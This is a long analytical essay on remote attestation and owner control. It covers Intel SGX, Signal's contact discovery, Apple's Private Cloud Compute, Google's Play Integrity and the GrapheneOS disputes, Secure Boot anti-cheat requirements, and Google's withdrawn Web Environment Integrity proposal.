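The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow offered critics a way to support security chips without accepting the restrictions. In a talk he gave in the summer of 2012, Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, described two ways to build them:

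- **Lockdown.** The device comes with keys that somebody else has chosen, and it will not start software signed with any other key.
- **Certainty.** The owner chooses which signers to trust. The device tells her truthfully who signed the software it finds, and she decides whether to run it.

Doctorow described the TPM as blocking software, although on a PC the firmware does this. His distinction between certainty and lockdown applies equally well to Secure Boot. A Windows 8 PC with custom mode could give certainty to an owner who replaced the keys, while a Windows 8 tablet offered only lockdown. He described Android at the time as freedom without certainty, because users could run any code but couldn't check before start-up that it was what they thought it was.

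He wanted certainty because secret software can do great harm when computers have cameras and microphones, drive cars or sit inside people's bodies. An owner can't defend herself against a program that her device hides from her.

But certainty, as he defined it, covers what the owner learns, not what she has to tell anyone else. A PC that gives her an accurate report can also produce an accurate quote for a bank, and the bank can still require her to run its preferred browser. Owner Override was meant to address requirements like the bank's.

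Doctorow also saw that giving owners control would not protect people who use computers they don't own, such as employees and children. In his example, a lawyer uses a PC in an internet café whose owner records every keystroke for the police. He imagined a small, trustworthy boot loader that could encrypt and suspend the café's system, start one the lawyer had brought, and erase her files afterwards. This would prevent the café from spying on her and prevent her from leaving anything harmful on its PC.

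He admitted he had no general solution. A lender that can remotely disable a pair of artificial legs can threaten the person wearing them, but a lender that can't may refuse to lease legs to anyone poor. AARG!Anonymous had defended the same bargain for film players, where much less was at stake.

The café customer needs an accurate report from the machine even if its owner would rather she didn't get one. A customer who sends data to a company's server is in the same position, except that she can't press a key on the server to start her own system.

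### Intel SGX and who may run an enclave

In 2015 Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program create an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system is not meant to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to main memory. It also measures the enclave's code as it loads, so a customer can ask for attestation of that program alone. Microsoft had wanted the same for NGSCB's agents, but SGX did not need the second operating-system kernel that NGSCB required.

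Intel at first controlled which enclaves could run. Before starting one, the processor required a token from a launch enclave that Intel had written and signed. Developers could run test enclaves freely, but the machine's operator could read the memory of those enclaves, so they could not protect secrets. To run a protected enclave, a developer had to reach a commercial agreement with Intel and get on its list of approved signers.

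Intel also ran the attestation service. A typical check went as follows:

1. The customer sends a request to the server, and the enclave produces a report containing its measurement and some data of its own, such as a public key.
2. Another Intel enclave on the server signs the report, turning it into a quote. The signature shows that it came from a genuine Intel processor without identifying which one.
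3. The customer, or a company acting for her, sends the quote to Intel.
4. Intel checks the signature and whether the processor has its security updates, then returns a signed answer.
5. The customer compares the enclave's measurement with the one she expects.

The company making the check had to register with Intel, and Intel's service had to be online when a new quote arrived.

Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas, computer scientists at MIT, criticised the launch rules in *Intel SGX Explained* (2016). They argued that because Intel made most of the world's PC and server processors, its power to approve enclaves could let it decide which software companies succeeded. They also pointed out that the launch rules weren't needed to keep an enclave's data secret. Their objection was stronger than the one Safford faced over the TPM, because Intel did have a list of approved software developers.

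Intel gave up much of this control from 2018. With flexible launch control, whoever configures the machine can choose the key that approves enclaves, and so run any enclave without Intel's permission. Linux developers insisted on this, and the SGX support they added to the main version of Linux in 2021 worked only on processors that let the operating system choose that key.

Intel also released tools that let others run the attestation service. A data centre can download and store Intel's certificates for its processors, then give them to customers, who check quotes themselves. Intel no longer has to answer each request, but it still certifies the processors, and customers still have to trust those certificates. The machine's owner can now approve software, but the design still prevents the owner from misreporting what the machine is running.

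Film companies also relied on SGX to stop customers from copying films. PC software for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs required it. Intel began dropping SGX from new desktop and laptop processors in 2021, and people who bought them could no longer play those discs on their PCs. Intel kept SGX on its server processors, where the customer usually wants protection from the operator.

### Signal's contact discovery

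Signal, the encrypted messaging app, needs to tell new users which of their contacts also use it. The simplest method is for a user's phone to send all her contacts' numbers to the company, but Signal did not want to receive them. Hashing the numbers first gives little protection, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer that hashes a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

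In September 2017 Moxie Marlinspike, one of Signal's founders, announced a solution in *Technology preview: Private contact discovery for Signal*. He proposed to reverse the usual arrangement, in which a company uses attestation to check a customer's device:

1. Signal's server runs the matching program in an SGX enclave.
2. The user's phone requests a quote and checks that the measurement matches one built into the app.
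3. The phone agrees an encryption key with the enclave and sends the numbers.
4. The enclave compares them with the list of registered users and returns the matches. The rest of the server handles only encrypted data.

Signal published the enclave's source code so that anyone could compile it and confirm that the result had the expected measurement. This addresses a weakness of ordinary attestation, since a hash alone doesn't show what a program does.

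Encryption does not hide which parts of memory an enclave reads. If the enclave looked up one phone number at a time, the operator could work out the numbers from those locations. Signal's first version therefore read through the entire list of registered users for every batch of requests. In 2022 Signal replaced this with a faster method that keeps rearranging the data, so the locations reveal almost nothing.

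A user has to trust Intel's processor design and certificates, and that somebody competent has examined the enclave's code. She also relies on the app to perform the check properly. She doesn't have to trust Signal's staff or the company that hosts the server with her address book, unless one of them can break the hardware.

In 2018 researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract SGX attestation keys with software alone, and Intel had to issue fixes. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key by placing equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. Intel says SGX is not designed to stop such physical attacks. An operator with a stolen key could imitate an enclave and read whatever customers sent to it. Weak tamper resistance helped PC owners in 2002 by limiting what a film company could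 enforce, but in the cloud it helps the operator against the people whose data it holds.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system that sends AI requests too demanding for an iPhone to servers that Apple designed and runs. Apple said that the servers would use the data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that its engineers would have no way to log in and view it.

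Apple backs these promises with attestation. It records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log from which it can't remove entries unnoticed. Before sending a request, the phone checks a server's attestation and encrypts the request only to servers whose software appears in the log. Apple also routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a particular server.

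An Apple employee, or a government putting pressure on Apple, might want to install a version of the software that kept copies of requests. Phones would not use that version unless Apple added it to the log, where outside researchers could find the entry and ask what the software did. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, so an unsafe version could still run for some weeks before anyone outside could examine it. In October 2024 Apple released tools for studying the software on a Mac and offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

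The design reduces what users have to take on faith, but almost all of what remains concerns Apple. They have to trust that Apple built the servers' chips as described and certified only genuine ones. They also depend on independent researchers to read the published software carefully. In Signal's system, Intel makes the chip and Signal writes the software, so Signal would need Intel's help to change the hardware secretly.

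Signal and Apple both accepted these limits voluntarily, because they wanted customers to believe a promise that words alone could not guarantee. AARG!Anonymous had defended this use of attestation in 2002. A bank can force a customer to accept such checks by refusing to serve her, but customers could not have forced Signal or Apple to accept them.

Users also have unequal control over the software that does the checking. Someone with an Android phone can compile Signal's app from its source code and inspect or change how it verifies the enclave. Doctorow's example of lockdown is the iPhone, which starts only an operating system that Apple has signed. Its owner can't replace the software that checks Apple's servers, so she relies on Apple's software to check whether Apple has kept its promise.

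## 2014 to 2026: integrity checks in phone apps and PC games

Banks, game companies and governments use attestation so that their servers can check a customer's phone, whereas with Signal and Apple the phone checks the company's server. Google has offered Android developers a tool for checking phones since 2014, first SafetyNet and now its successor, the Play Integrity API.

According to *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a SafetyNet check began when an app's server sent the phone a fresh random number. Google's software on the phone ran several checks and sent the results to Google, which returned a signed verdict for the app to pass to its server. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) cites earlier research that identified 62 apps using SafetyNet, none of which implemented its checks correctly.

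By May 2017 developers could also hide their apps in Google's Play Store from phones that failed SafetyNet. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites an Android Police headline stating that Netflix "was just the start".

Google began retiring SafetyNet in 2022 and switched it off in January 2025, according to Google's *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*. The change had little effect on who could use which apps. GrapheneOS's *Misinformation about SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation* says that apps requiring Google's certification had already rejected GrapheneOS, an operating system built for privacy and security, under SafetyNet.

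### From the app's request to the server's decision

Suppose a customer uses her bank's app to send €500. Going by Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the check works roughly like this:

1. The app hashes the details of the payment and asks Google's software on the phone for a token that covers the hash.
2. Google's software collects evidence about the phone and the app. On Android 13 or later, this includes a statement about how the phone started, signed by a key in protected hardware.
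3. Google judges the evidence and returns its verdicts in an encrypted token.
4. The app sends the token to the bank's server with the payment request.
5. The server asks Google to decrypt the token. It then checks that the token is recent and covers this payment, so that nobody can reuse it for another one.
6. The server reads the verdicts and decides whether to make the payment, ask for more proof of identity or refuse.

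The phone is the attester, Google is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. The bank gets Google's conclusion rather than the measurements it would get if it checked TPM quotes itself.

One verdict tells the bank whether the app matches the version on Google Play, and another whether the customer got it there. The third concerns the phone and has three levels, which Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines:

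- **Basic integrity.** The phone passes basic checks, but its system may be uncertified and its boot loader unlocked. An unlocked boot loader will start a system that the manufacturer has not approved.
- **Device integrity.** The phone is a genuine Android device that Google has certified. On Android 13 or later, the hardware must also prove that the boot loader is locked and that the system is a certified one from the manufacturer.
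- **Strong integrity.** On Android 13 or later, the phone must meet device integrity and have had security updates within the past year. On older versions, it needs hardware-backed proof of how it started, but no recent update.

These rules produce some odd results. The phones in this table are invented, and all of them have working attestation hardware.

| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
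| Manufacturer's Android 15, updated last month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer's Android 14, last updated two years ago | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manufacturer's Android 12, last updated in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GrapheneOS, updated last week | Yes | No | No |
| Android 14 with an unlocked boot loader | Yes | No | No |

Google advises developers who rely on strong integrity to check the Android version as well, which would let them treat the Android 12 phone differently.

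The hardware-backed statement comes from key attestation, in which the phone's protected hardware creates a new key and issues a certificate for it. The certificate records whether the boot loader is locked, which key signed the operating system and how recent its security updates are. As Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains, the server can follow a chain of certificates from this one to a Google root key.

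In May 2025 Google began requiring this hardware evidence for every device verdict on Android 13 or later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that strong verdicts fell by about 14.5 per cent, while device integrity verdicts changed by only about 0.4 per cent. The change let Google collect about 90 per cent fewer signals from each phone for the default verdicts, so owners gained some privacy.

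Developers can ask Google for more than the default information, such as whether another app could be recording the screen or whether Google's malware scanner has found something dangerous. Google can also store three yes-or-no values about a phone for each developer, which survive a factory reset. A company can use them to recognise a phone that has already had a free trial, but the phone could still be marked after someone else buys it second-hand.

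The owner can check in the Play Store's settings whether her phone is certified. She can't read the token, because only Google or the developer's server can decrypt it. Of the five powers, she therefore has little power to inspect and none to misreport. She can decline by not using the app. On some phones she can also install a system signed with her own keys, but a phone running that system will not pass the device integrity check.

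Apple's equivalent, App Attest, involves Apple less often. *Establishing app integrity*, guidance from Germany's Interior Ministry (BMI) for the country's identity wallet, describes two stages. When someone first opens an app, the iPhone creates a key pair, which Apple certifies, and the app's server stores the public key. From then on, the phone uses the private key to sign random numbers from the server. A counter goes up with each signature, which helps the server spot a copied reply. Developers of independent operating systems have not complained that App Attest rejects their systems on iPhones, because iPhones refuse to start those systems.

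### Google's approval and the phone's security

GrapheneOS keeps the boot loader locked and checks its own software at start-up, but Google has not certified it. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that apps reject it only because it does not license Google Mobile Services, Google's package of apps and services for Android. The guide proposes that banks use key attestation directly. A bank would verify the certificates up to Google's root key, read which key signed the operating system, and compare that key with those GrapheneOS publishes for each phone model it supports.

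The table supports much of their complaint. A phone that has gone years without a security update can meet device integrity, while a GrapheneOS phone updated last week cannot. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports that the developers made the same point about Revolut, a banking app that some of their users had trouble logging in to. Revolut cited security, according to GrapheneOS, but its app still supported Android 9, which dates from 2018.

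Device integrity does measure some security, though. A locked boot loader makes it much harder for a thief or a virus to replace the operating system unnoticed, and Google puts certified devices through hundreds of compatibility tests. GrapheneOS's argument is weaker for phones with unlocked boot loaders, whose owners have given up that protection. GrapheneOS's best point is that Google gives the same verdict to a locked GrapheneOS phone as to an unlocked phone running an unknown system, although the hardware can distinguish them.

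Google replies that developers are responsible for any refusals. The API, it says, "does not block access to any functionality itself", and instead of refusing less trusted phones, a developer might require an extra identity check or group them on the same game server. Google also advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, to learn how many customers a rule would affect.

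That answer is reasonable for other companies' apps, but Google also blocks some phones from features in its own apps. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that Google Wallet does not allow contactless payments on phones with modified systems. GrapheneOS called the restriction a "phony security check".

Banks have better reasons for caution than GrapheneOS acknowledges. Criminals distribute altered copies of banking apps that steal passwords, and European law generally makes banks refund unauthorised payments. EU payment rules also require banks to guard against altered software and devices, including alterations by the payer. A bank that relies on Google's verdict can say that it followed common practice. If it accepts GrapheneOS, it has to assess the system itself and keep the list of keys up to date, for a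 small number of customers. I suspect this difference matters more to most banks than their opinion of GrapheneOS's security.

A dispute over the technical side of the banks' case arose in the Netherlands in autumn 2026, when users reported that ASN Bank's app had begun to block payments through Wero, a European payment service, on GrapheneOS, though not consistently. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects their reports and the company replies they reposted, which the companies had not published themselves. In one reply, EPI, the company behind Wero, argued that key attestation can prove that a key is in protected hardware but cannot verify the app or the running operating system. It added that Play Integrity combines more signals and that EPI's fraud models need them.

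EPI was right that key attestation describes the system as it was at startup, so it can miss a later attack. But its broader claim conflicts with Google's documentation, which describes key attestation as a way for apps to verify the state of the device. According to GrapheneOS, the certificate also identifies the app, its version and the key that signed it. The extra information EPI gets from Play Integrity is therefore mainly signs of fraud, such as known malware or an unusual number of requests. A bank could use those signs to raise or lower its suspicion of a customer without making Google's certification a condition of payment.

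Determined attackers sometimes get past all of these checks, so even a good verdict is only evidence that a phone is safe.

IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* reports GrapheneOS's estimate that six to eight companies, with about 12 banking apps between them, had made changes specifically to allow its operating system. GrapheneOS also estimates that about 90 per cent of banking apps work on the system. Both figures come from the project, which has an interest both in reassuring new users and in complaining about the apps that exclude them.

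### Identity wallets and age checks

European governments are introducing identity wallets, apps that let people prove who they are, or how old they are, to public offices and companies. Each country will probably issue only one official wallet, so people who dislike its rules may not have an alternative, whereas bank customers can look for another bank.

The German guidance requires strong integrity on Android 13 or later and device integrity on Android 9 to 12. An Android 14 phone that had missed 13 months of updates would therefore fail, while an Android 12 phone that had missed four years could pass. BMI also tells developers to use a type of request whose token the wallet's server can decrypt without contacting Google. It tells them not to use the verdict about other apps on the phone, partly because doing so might exclude people who use screen readers. BMI says key attestation could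 support systems without Google's services.

The same ministry had called in 2012 for owners to have "complete control" over trusted computing in their devices. Its guidance allows for that control, but an owner who replaces her operating system won't be able to use the wallet unless its developers build the key-attestation route.

Waag, a Dutch research institute, reports that the Dutch and Italian wallets use Play Integrity unconditionally. According to its opinion piece, the EU's technical framework recommends attestation from Google and Apple without requiring it, but Italy treated the recommendation as an obligation. Switzerland dropped Play Integrity because of concerns about data protection, sovereignty and freedom of choice, and uses Android's own attestation instead. Its decision is evidence that a government wallet can be secure without Google's verdict.

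Dutch officials gave security and broad coverage of users as their reasons and said they were still reviewing support for other platforms, Hashim reported in June 2026 (*EU Digital Identity Wallet Faces Scrutiny Over Reliance on Apple and Google*). Coverage is a fair reason to support Google's and Apple's phones first, but it doesn't explain why the wallet should refuse the others.

The EU's age-check app raises the same problem. The project's website, ageverification.dev, describes an early version meant only for demonstration and lists checks based on Play Integrity and App Attest among its planned features. A contributor urged the developers to abandon the plan in a public request, *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*. PPC Land's *EU age verification app faces criticism over Google dependency* noted that the project's definition of a genuine phone would exclude GrapheneOS and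 LineageOS, another independent version of Android. If websites accepted only this app as proof of age, adults whose phones run these systems could not use those sites.

Waag considers Play Integrity a clear violation of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts how the largest technology companies can favour their own services. The European Commission fined Google €890 million under that law in July 2026. According to *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026), the decision concerned search results and rules against steering Play Store customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It did not settle whether Google may tie a security verdict to its own licence. GrapheneOS has threatened legal action against contractors it believes block its system on behalf of banks and governments.

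### Who should certify a phone

Several European companies want to replace Google's verdict with one of their own. Volla, a German phone maker, leads a project called UnifiedAttestation with partners including Murena, which makes the Google-free system /e/OS. Watson's *Google bestimmt, welche Apps auf einem Smartphone laufen* describes the plan. The members would test and certify one another's systems, and a service run by more than one organisation would confirm to an app that a phone's certificate was valid. Anyone would be able to inspect the code.

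App developers would have to add support for it, as Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* pointed out. Volla says that takes only a few lines of code, but a bank would also need a reason to trust the judgement of a group that would be certifying its own members' products.

GrapheneOS opposes the plan for that reason. "It shouldn't be legal when Google does it," its developers wrote, and they thought the same about Volla and Murena doing it. According to Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google*, they would prefer banks and governments to publish security standards and let independent bodies certify any system that meets them.

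This resembles property-based attestation, and it too would exclude someone who compiles her own version of GrapheneOS and can't pay for a certificate. The list of keys in GrapheneOS's own guide would also exclude her. Both proposals let owners choose from more approved systems but don't give them the freedom to alter the one they choose.

Google could make it easier for developers to use key attestation directly. Google's *How Android Strongbox and Open Standards Enable the Future* calls protected hardware "a native platform capability available to every wallet", but Google recommends that developers use Play Integrity to benefit from key attestation. Developers who follow that advice save work but also adopt Google's rule about certified systems.

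### PC games that require Secure Boot

Game companies have the most direct reason to distrust a device's owner, because a player who cheats usually installs the cheat herself. Some cheats run in the Windows kernel, where they can read the positions of hidden opponents and conceal themselves from the game. Companies respond with anti-cheat drivers that also run in the kernel, but a cheat that loads before the driver can evade its checks. Secure Boot makes this harder by blocking unapproved boot loaders.

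Riot Games has required a TPM and Secure Boot for its shooter Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021. In autumn 2025, Electronic Arts and Activision required both for Battlefield 6 and Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, two of the year's biggest releases.

For Black Ops 7, Activision uses remote attestation through Microsoft's servers to check whether Secure Boot is on. The check relies on the TPM's own record of the setting, because a cheat that controls Windows could fake what Windows reports to the game. A TPM can also give the company a lasting way to recognise a PC, so a banned player can't return just by reinstalling Windows and opening a new account.

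Players objected first to the inconvenience. Many had suitable PCs with Secure Boot turned off, and had to change firmware settings they had never seen before. Some also had to convert their disks to a newer format, and a mistake could leave the PC unable to start. People with older machines had to replace hardware or give up the game. Linux users couldn't play either, mainly because the anti-cheat drivers worked only on Windows. Other players disliked giving a game company's driver such deep access to their computers.

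EA also added the requirement to Battlefield 2042 in May 2025, more than three years after the game's release. People who had already bought it had to comply or stop playing online. Stallman had warned that publishers could change the terms like this once customers depended on a program.

Christian Buhl, the technical director of Battlefield 6, said he wished the game did not need Secure Boot and admitted that it kept some people from playing. EA reported that its anti-cheat system had blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first days of the game's public test. That count covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it how many attempts Secure Boot stopped. EA also said that Secure Boot was not a complete solution to cheating.

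Even so, I think the game companies' case is stronger than Google's case for refusing GrapheneOS in Google Wallet. A cheater spoils the game for the other players, who have no good way to protect themselves. Most PC owners can also pass the check by changing a setting and keep using Windows as before, whereas a GrapheneOS user has to replace her operating system.

### What refusing now costs

Schoen warned in 2003 that owners who refused to attest would lose access, and this has come true for particular services. A player who leaves Secure Boot off can't play Battlefield 6, and a GrapheneOS user can't pay in shops with Google Wallet. But GrapheneOS estimates that nine in ten banking apps still work on its system. If that is about right, the general loss of access that critics feared has not happened.

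How much the owner loses also depends on where she lives. Keverenge lists other contactless payment apps that work on GrapheneOS, including Curve Pay across much of Europe, PayPal in Germany and CommBank in Australia. North America has few alternatives, although about 35 per cent of GrapheneOS's users live there. This fits Schoen's reasoning that pressure on an owner depends on whether she has other options.

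Wero is due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. One user reported that iDEAL still worked on his system but Wero's integrity check failed. If that continues after iDEAL disappears, he will lose a service he already had, which Schoen had warned could happen to users of unusual systems.

The checks may also affect people using devices other than Android phones. Google's reCAPTCHA, a widely used test for telling people from bots, can in some situations prompt visitors to scan a code with a phone. According to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, GrapheneOS warned that this could let Google require an iPhone or a certified Android phone for much of the web, even for someone browsing on a Linux PC.

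## 2023: Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would let any website check a visitor's device. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) modelled it on Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest, which phone apps already used for such checks. Google announced a prototype on 8 May, faced a wave of protest in July, and withdrew the proposal on 2 November.

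### What a website would have received

Suppose a ticket seller wants to know whether a buyer is a person or a bot. Under WEI, the check would have gone like this:

1. The seller's page asks the browser for a token and supplies details of the purchase request. The browser adds the site's domain and hashes the result.
2. The browser passes the hash to a party that can judge the device, usually the operating system's vendor. On Android this would be Google Play.
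3. The vendor judges the device and signs a token containing its verdict and the hash.
4. The page sends the token to the seller's server with the purchase request.
5. The server checks the signature, whether it trusts that vendor, and whether the token is recent and matches the request. Then it decides whether to sell the ticket.

As in Play Integrity, the hash tied the token to one request and the vendor acted as the verifier, though Wiser and colleagues called the vendor the attester.

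The token would have contained the vendor's name and the vendor's verdict on the device. The engineers had not decided how detailed the verdict should be, whether to name the browser, or whether to help sites limit how often one device could make requests. They ruled out giving websites a unique device number.

Wiser and colleagues wanted to help sites detect fake engagement on social media, bots that inflate advertising figures, phishing, stolen accounts and cheating in online games. Sites already tried to do this by fingerprinting, or combining details such as a browser's fonts and screen size to identify it almost uniquely. Fingerprinting also lets companies track people from site to site. They hoped a short verdict from a trusted party could replace fingerprinting.

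WEI was not meant to interfere with browser extensions, and even a modified browser could have requested a token. This limited what a token could prove, because a player who cheated with an extension, in an ordinary browser on an approved phone, would still have received a good verdict.

The engineers also wanted people to be able to keep using the web without attestation. But a site that received tokens from most of its visitors could turn away the rest. Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that some sites might exclude whole operating systems, and that some might also exclude browsers if the token named the browser.

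### Holding tokens back

The engineers' main idea for preventing this was a holdback. For a small share of browser-and-site pairs, the platform would send no token and behave as if the device did not support WEI. They did not say how large the share should be. Suppose it is a tenth, and the ticket seller has 100,000 genuine visitors a day, all with suitable devices. If the seller requires a token, it turns away 10,000 of them.

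The platform would choose each pair separately, so the refusals would not always affect the same people. Someone who uses 20 sites that all require tokens would lose access to two on average. Only about 12 per cent of such users would keep access to all 20, so almost everyone would have a reason to complain.

A visitor who had turned WEI off, or who used an operating system that no vendor approved, would look the same to the site as one in the holdback. Like Schoen's Owner Override, the holdback was meant to let owners refuse attestation without a penalty, but it did not require anyone to give a false report.

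It would also have made the signal less useful against bots. In another invented example, the seller gets 10,000 visits. Of these, 8,000 come from people whose devices can attest, 500 from people whose devices can't, and 1,500 from bots that can't get a token.

| | No holdback | Holdback of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a token | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| People without a token | 500 | 1,300 |
| Bots without a token | 1,500 | 1,500 |
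| Bots as a share of visits without a token | 75% | 54% |

Wiser (2023) raised this problem himself in *Intent to Prototype*, a discussion on a mailing list for developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. A bot that expected a bad verdict could send no token and pass as a held-back visitor. Online anti-fraud companies had already told his team that a holdback would make WEI less useful to them.

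The seller could still skip the CAPTCHA test for the 7,200 visits with tokens. It could also estimate the size of the holdback, since 7,200 tokens imply 8,000 visits from suitable devices. About 800 of the 2,800 visits without a token would therefore be in the holdback, but the seller could not tell which ones.

With a holdback, WEI could not serve uses that needed a definite answer about every visitor. Wiser and colleagues noted that sites relied on fingerprinting for those uses, so sites would probably have continued to fingerprint visitors. That would have weakened the main privacy argument for WEI.

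Rick Byers, a Google engineer who helps approve new features for Chromium, questioned whether definite answers were possible, since someone could connect a bot to the screen, keyboard and mouse of a genuine device. He also pointed out that bots could hide among people with old, new or unsupported browsers even without a holdback. In the example, these are the 500 people whose devices can't attest.

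### Would the holdback have lasted?

Whether a site tolerates a holdback depends on how much it would lose by turning away visitors without tokens. If each genuine visit is worth €0.50 to the ticket seller with 100,000 daily visitors, requiring tokens costs it €5,000 a day under a 10% holdback, but only €500 under a 1% holdback. A seller that loses €2,000 a day to bots would require tokens under the 1% holdback but not the 10% one.

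EFF's *WEI?*, published in August 2023, predicted that many sites would accept the loss. Sites could also tell customers to reset their browser data until they got a token. If each reset gave a new chance, the share of visitors without a token would fall from a tenth to a hundredth after one reset and a thousandth after two. Making each device's holdback status permanent would have prevented this, but Wiser and colleagues wanted to let people reset the data behind their tokens to protect their privacy.

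Google would also have had a conflict of interest in setting the holdback's size. As the EFF pointed out, a smaller holdback would have let Google confirm more ad clicks as genuine and charge more for them. A larger one would mainly have helped competing browsers. Byers suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it if the benefits were clear and no harm appeared. But a site that wanted to exclude people could have waited until the holdback was small.

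Philipp Pfeiffenberger of Google, one of the proposal's four authors, later gave a more basic reason for doubt. He told a September 2023 meeting of W3C, the web standards organisation, that "neither the browser nor the user is incentivized to maintain the holdback", according to the minutes in *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023). A customer who can't buy a ticket without a token wants the token, even if withholding it from her might help other people. A browser that dropped its holdback would work on more sites than competitors that kept theirs.

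I think a voluntary holdback would probably have shrunk until sites could ignore it. A compulsory one might have lasted, as the secret ballot has, but the proposal included no one who could have enforced it.

### What the opponents objected to

Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi opposed WEI, as gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* reported. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the proposal "contradicts our principles and vision for the Web". Anyone can build a browser by following the web's common standards, and Mozilla did not want a single party to decide which devices, operating systems and browsers could take part.

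The explainer answered that vendors would have to serve every browser on the same terms, provided it met some basic requirements. Vendors might also certify new browsers, so that a developer would not have to persuade each website's operator separately. But the developer would still have needed permission from a few operating-system vendors, some of which make competing browsers. The explainer had no comparable answer for developers of new operating systems.

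Vivaldi, whose browser is based on Chromium, warned that refusing to adopt WEI might not protect its users, because sites could turn them away for lacking a token. It also feared that Google would make its popular sites depend on the feature. In May, Byers had asked Wiser a similar question about what would happen to people who built their own browsers. Wiser replied that the holdback, the weakest part of the plan, might end up protecting them.

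Brave, which also builds on Chromium, said it would leave WEI out of its browser. Snyder, writing for the company in *Web Environment Integrity*, objected that the proposal moved power from users to large websites, including Google's. He described it as one of several Google projects that made it harder to block trackers or unwanted parts of a page.

Wiser answered the critics in a message on GitHub, where Google's engineers had published the explainer. He wrote that WEI was not designed to single out browsers or extensions. Browsers were becoming more private, and he expected sites without a new tool to demand more logins, puzzles and text-message codes, or to fingerprint visitors more aggressively.

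Much of that forecast has come true. Mozilla (2026) reports that people who use private windows or VPNs now often run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. So Wiser was right that sites needed some way to deal with bots, but it does not follow that they needed a verdict on the visitor's device.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF, 2023) called WEI a "gross injustice" that threatened people's freedom to choose their browser. The explainer reasonably addressed this concern for modified browsers, which could still request tokens, but not for people who modified the operating system. At the September meeting, Pfeiffenberger acknowledged that much of the criticism concerned this lower level, including phones with unlocked boot loaders.

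WEI would not have blocked extensions itself, but Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, expected publishers to start rejecting browsers that supported them. Chrome on phones already lacked extensions, so publishers could have done this without losing Chrome's mobile users.

The EFF's central objection was the one Schoen had raised in 2003, that a user could decline to attest but could not give false information. It added that privacy tools already protect people by sending websites believable but false details about their devices. The EFF compared the proposal to handcuffing every customer who enters a shop, which would reduce shoplifting but burden honest customers to solve the shop's problem.

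The EFF overstated how much WEI would reveal. It described a detailed report on a device's software, but the engineers planned a short verdict. The difference matters for privacy but not for control, because a site can refuse people on the basis of a single yes or no. The EFF did not want to ban remote attestation, and suggested that voting machine makers could use it to check their equipment and human rights workers could use it to check their devices for spyware.

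### From prototype to withdrawal

The engineers discussed WEI with a W3C anti-fraud group on 28 April 2023. When Wiser announced the prototype on 8 May, Google planned to start with Chrome on Android and with WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages. Few outsiders responded at first. On 12 May a commenter with a modified phone objected that websites could lock her out, and Wiser wrote that he had "the same concerns".

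The wider public noticed in July. TechRadar's *Google's new plan for the future of the web* reported that many users considered the idea a form of DRM. On 20 July Palmer urged his former colleagues to retract it because "the customer is now the adversary". Critics flooded Wiser's GitHub page with comments. Some people made threats or published private information about the engineers, according to Byers, who told the team to ignore any forum where this was happening.

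The engineers closed and locked discussions on the page. In a message copied in *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, Wiser promised to look for a better forum and improve the explainer. Meanwhile, Google was adding WEI code to Chromium. One commenter said this made the request for feedback look insincere. Mike Taylor, another Chromium developer, replied that the project's developers routinely built features in a disabled state before deciding whether to release them.

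On 28 July Byers wrote that he would not approve the proposal as it stood. Google needed approval from people in his position even to begin a limited public trial. In August the W3C declined to take a position because nobody had submitted WEI to it for review.

At the September meeting, Pfeiffenberger said that his team was stopping work on WEI for the web, and that sites must not be able to require particular browsers. Nick Doty, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that people had raised these concerns before. The explainer had credited Doty with pointing out problems with an earlier version. On 2 November, Wiser announced the formal withdrawal and said Google would remove the code from Chromium.

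Unlike with Palladium, there is good evidence that criticism changed Google's plan, because the engineers gave it as their reason. It is harder to say whose criticism mattered most. Byers had asked difficult questions in May, but it was only after the July protests that he said publicly he would not approve the proposal.

### Why Apple met less resistance

Apple had shipped a similar system in 2022, called Private Access Tokens. HTTP Toolkit, which makes software for inspecting web traffic, explains how they work in Apple's Safari browser. Put together with the published design, a check goes roughly like this:

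1. A website, or a company that protects it from attacks, is unsure about a visitor and sends her browser a challenge.
2. Safari asks Apple to vouch for the device, and Apple checks that it is genuine.
3. Apple forwards the request to a separate token issuer, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which signs a token.
4. Safari sends the token to the website, which can then let the visitor skip a CAPTCHA.

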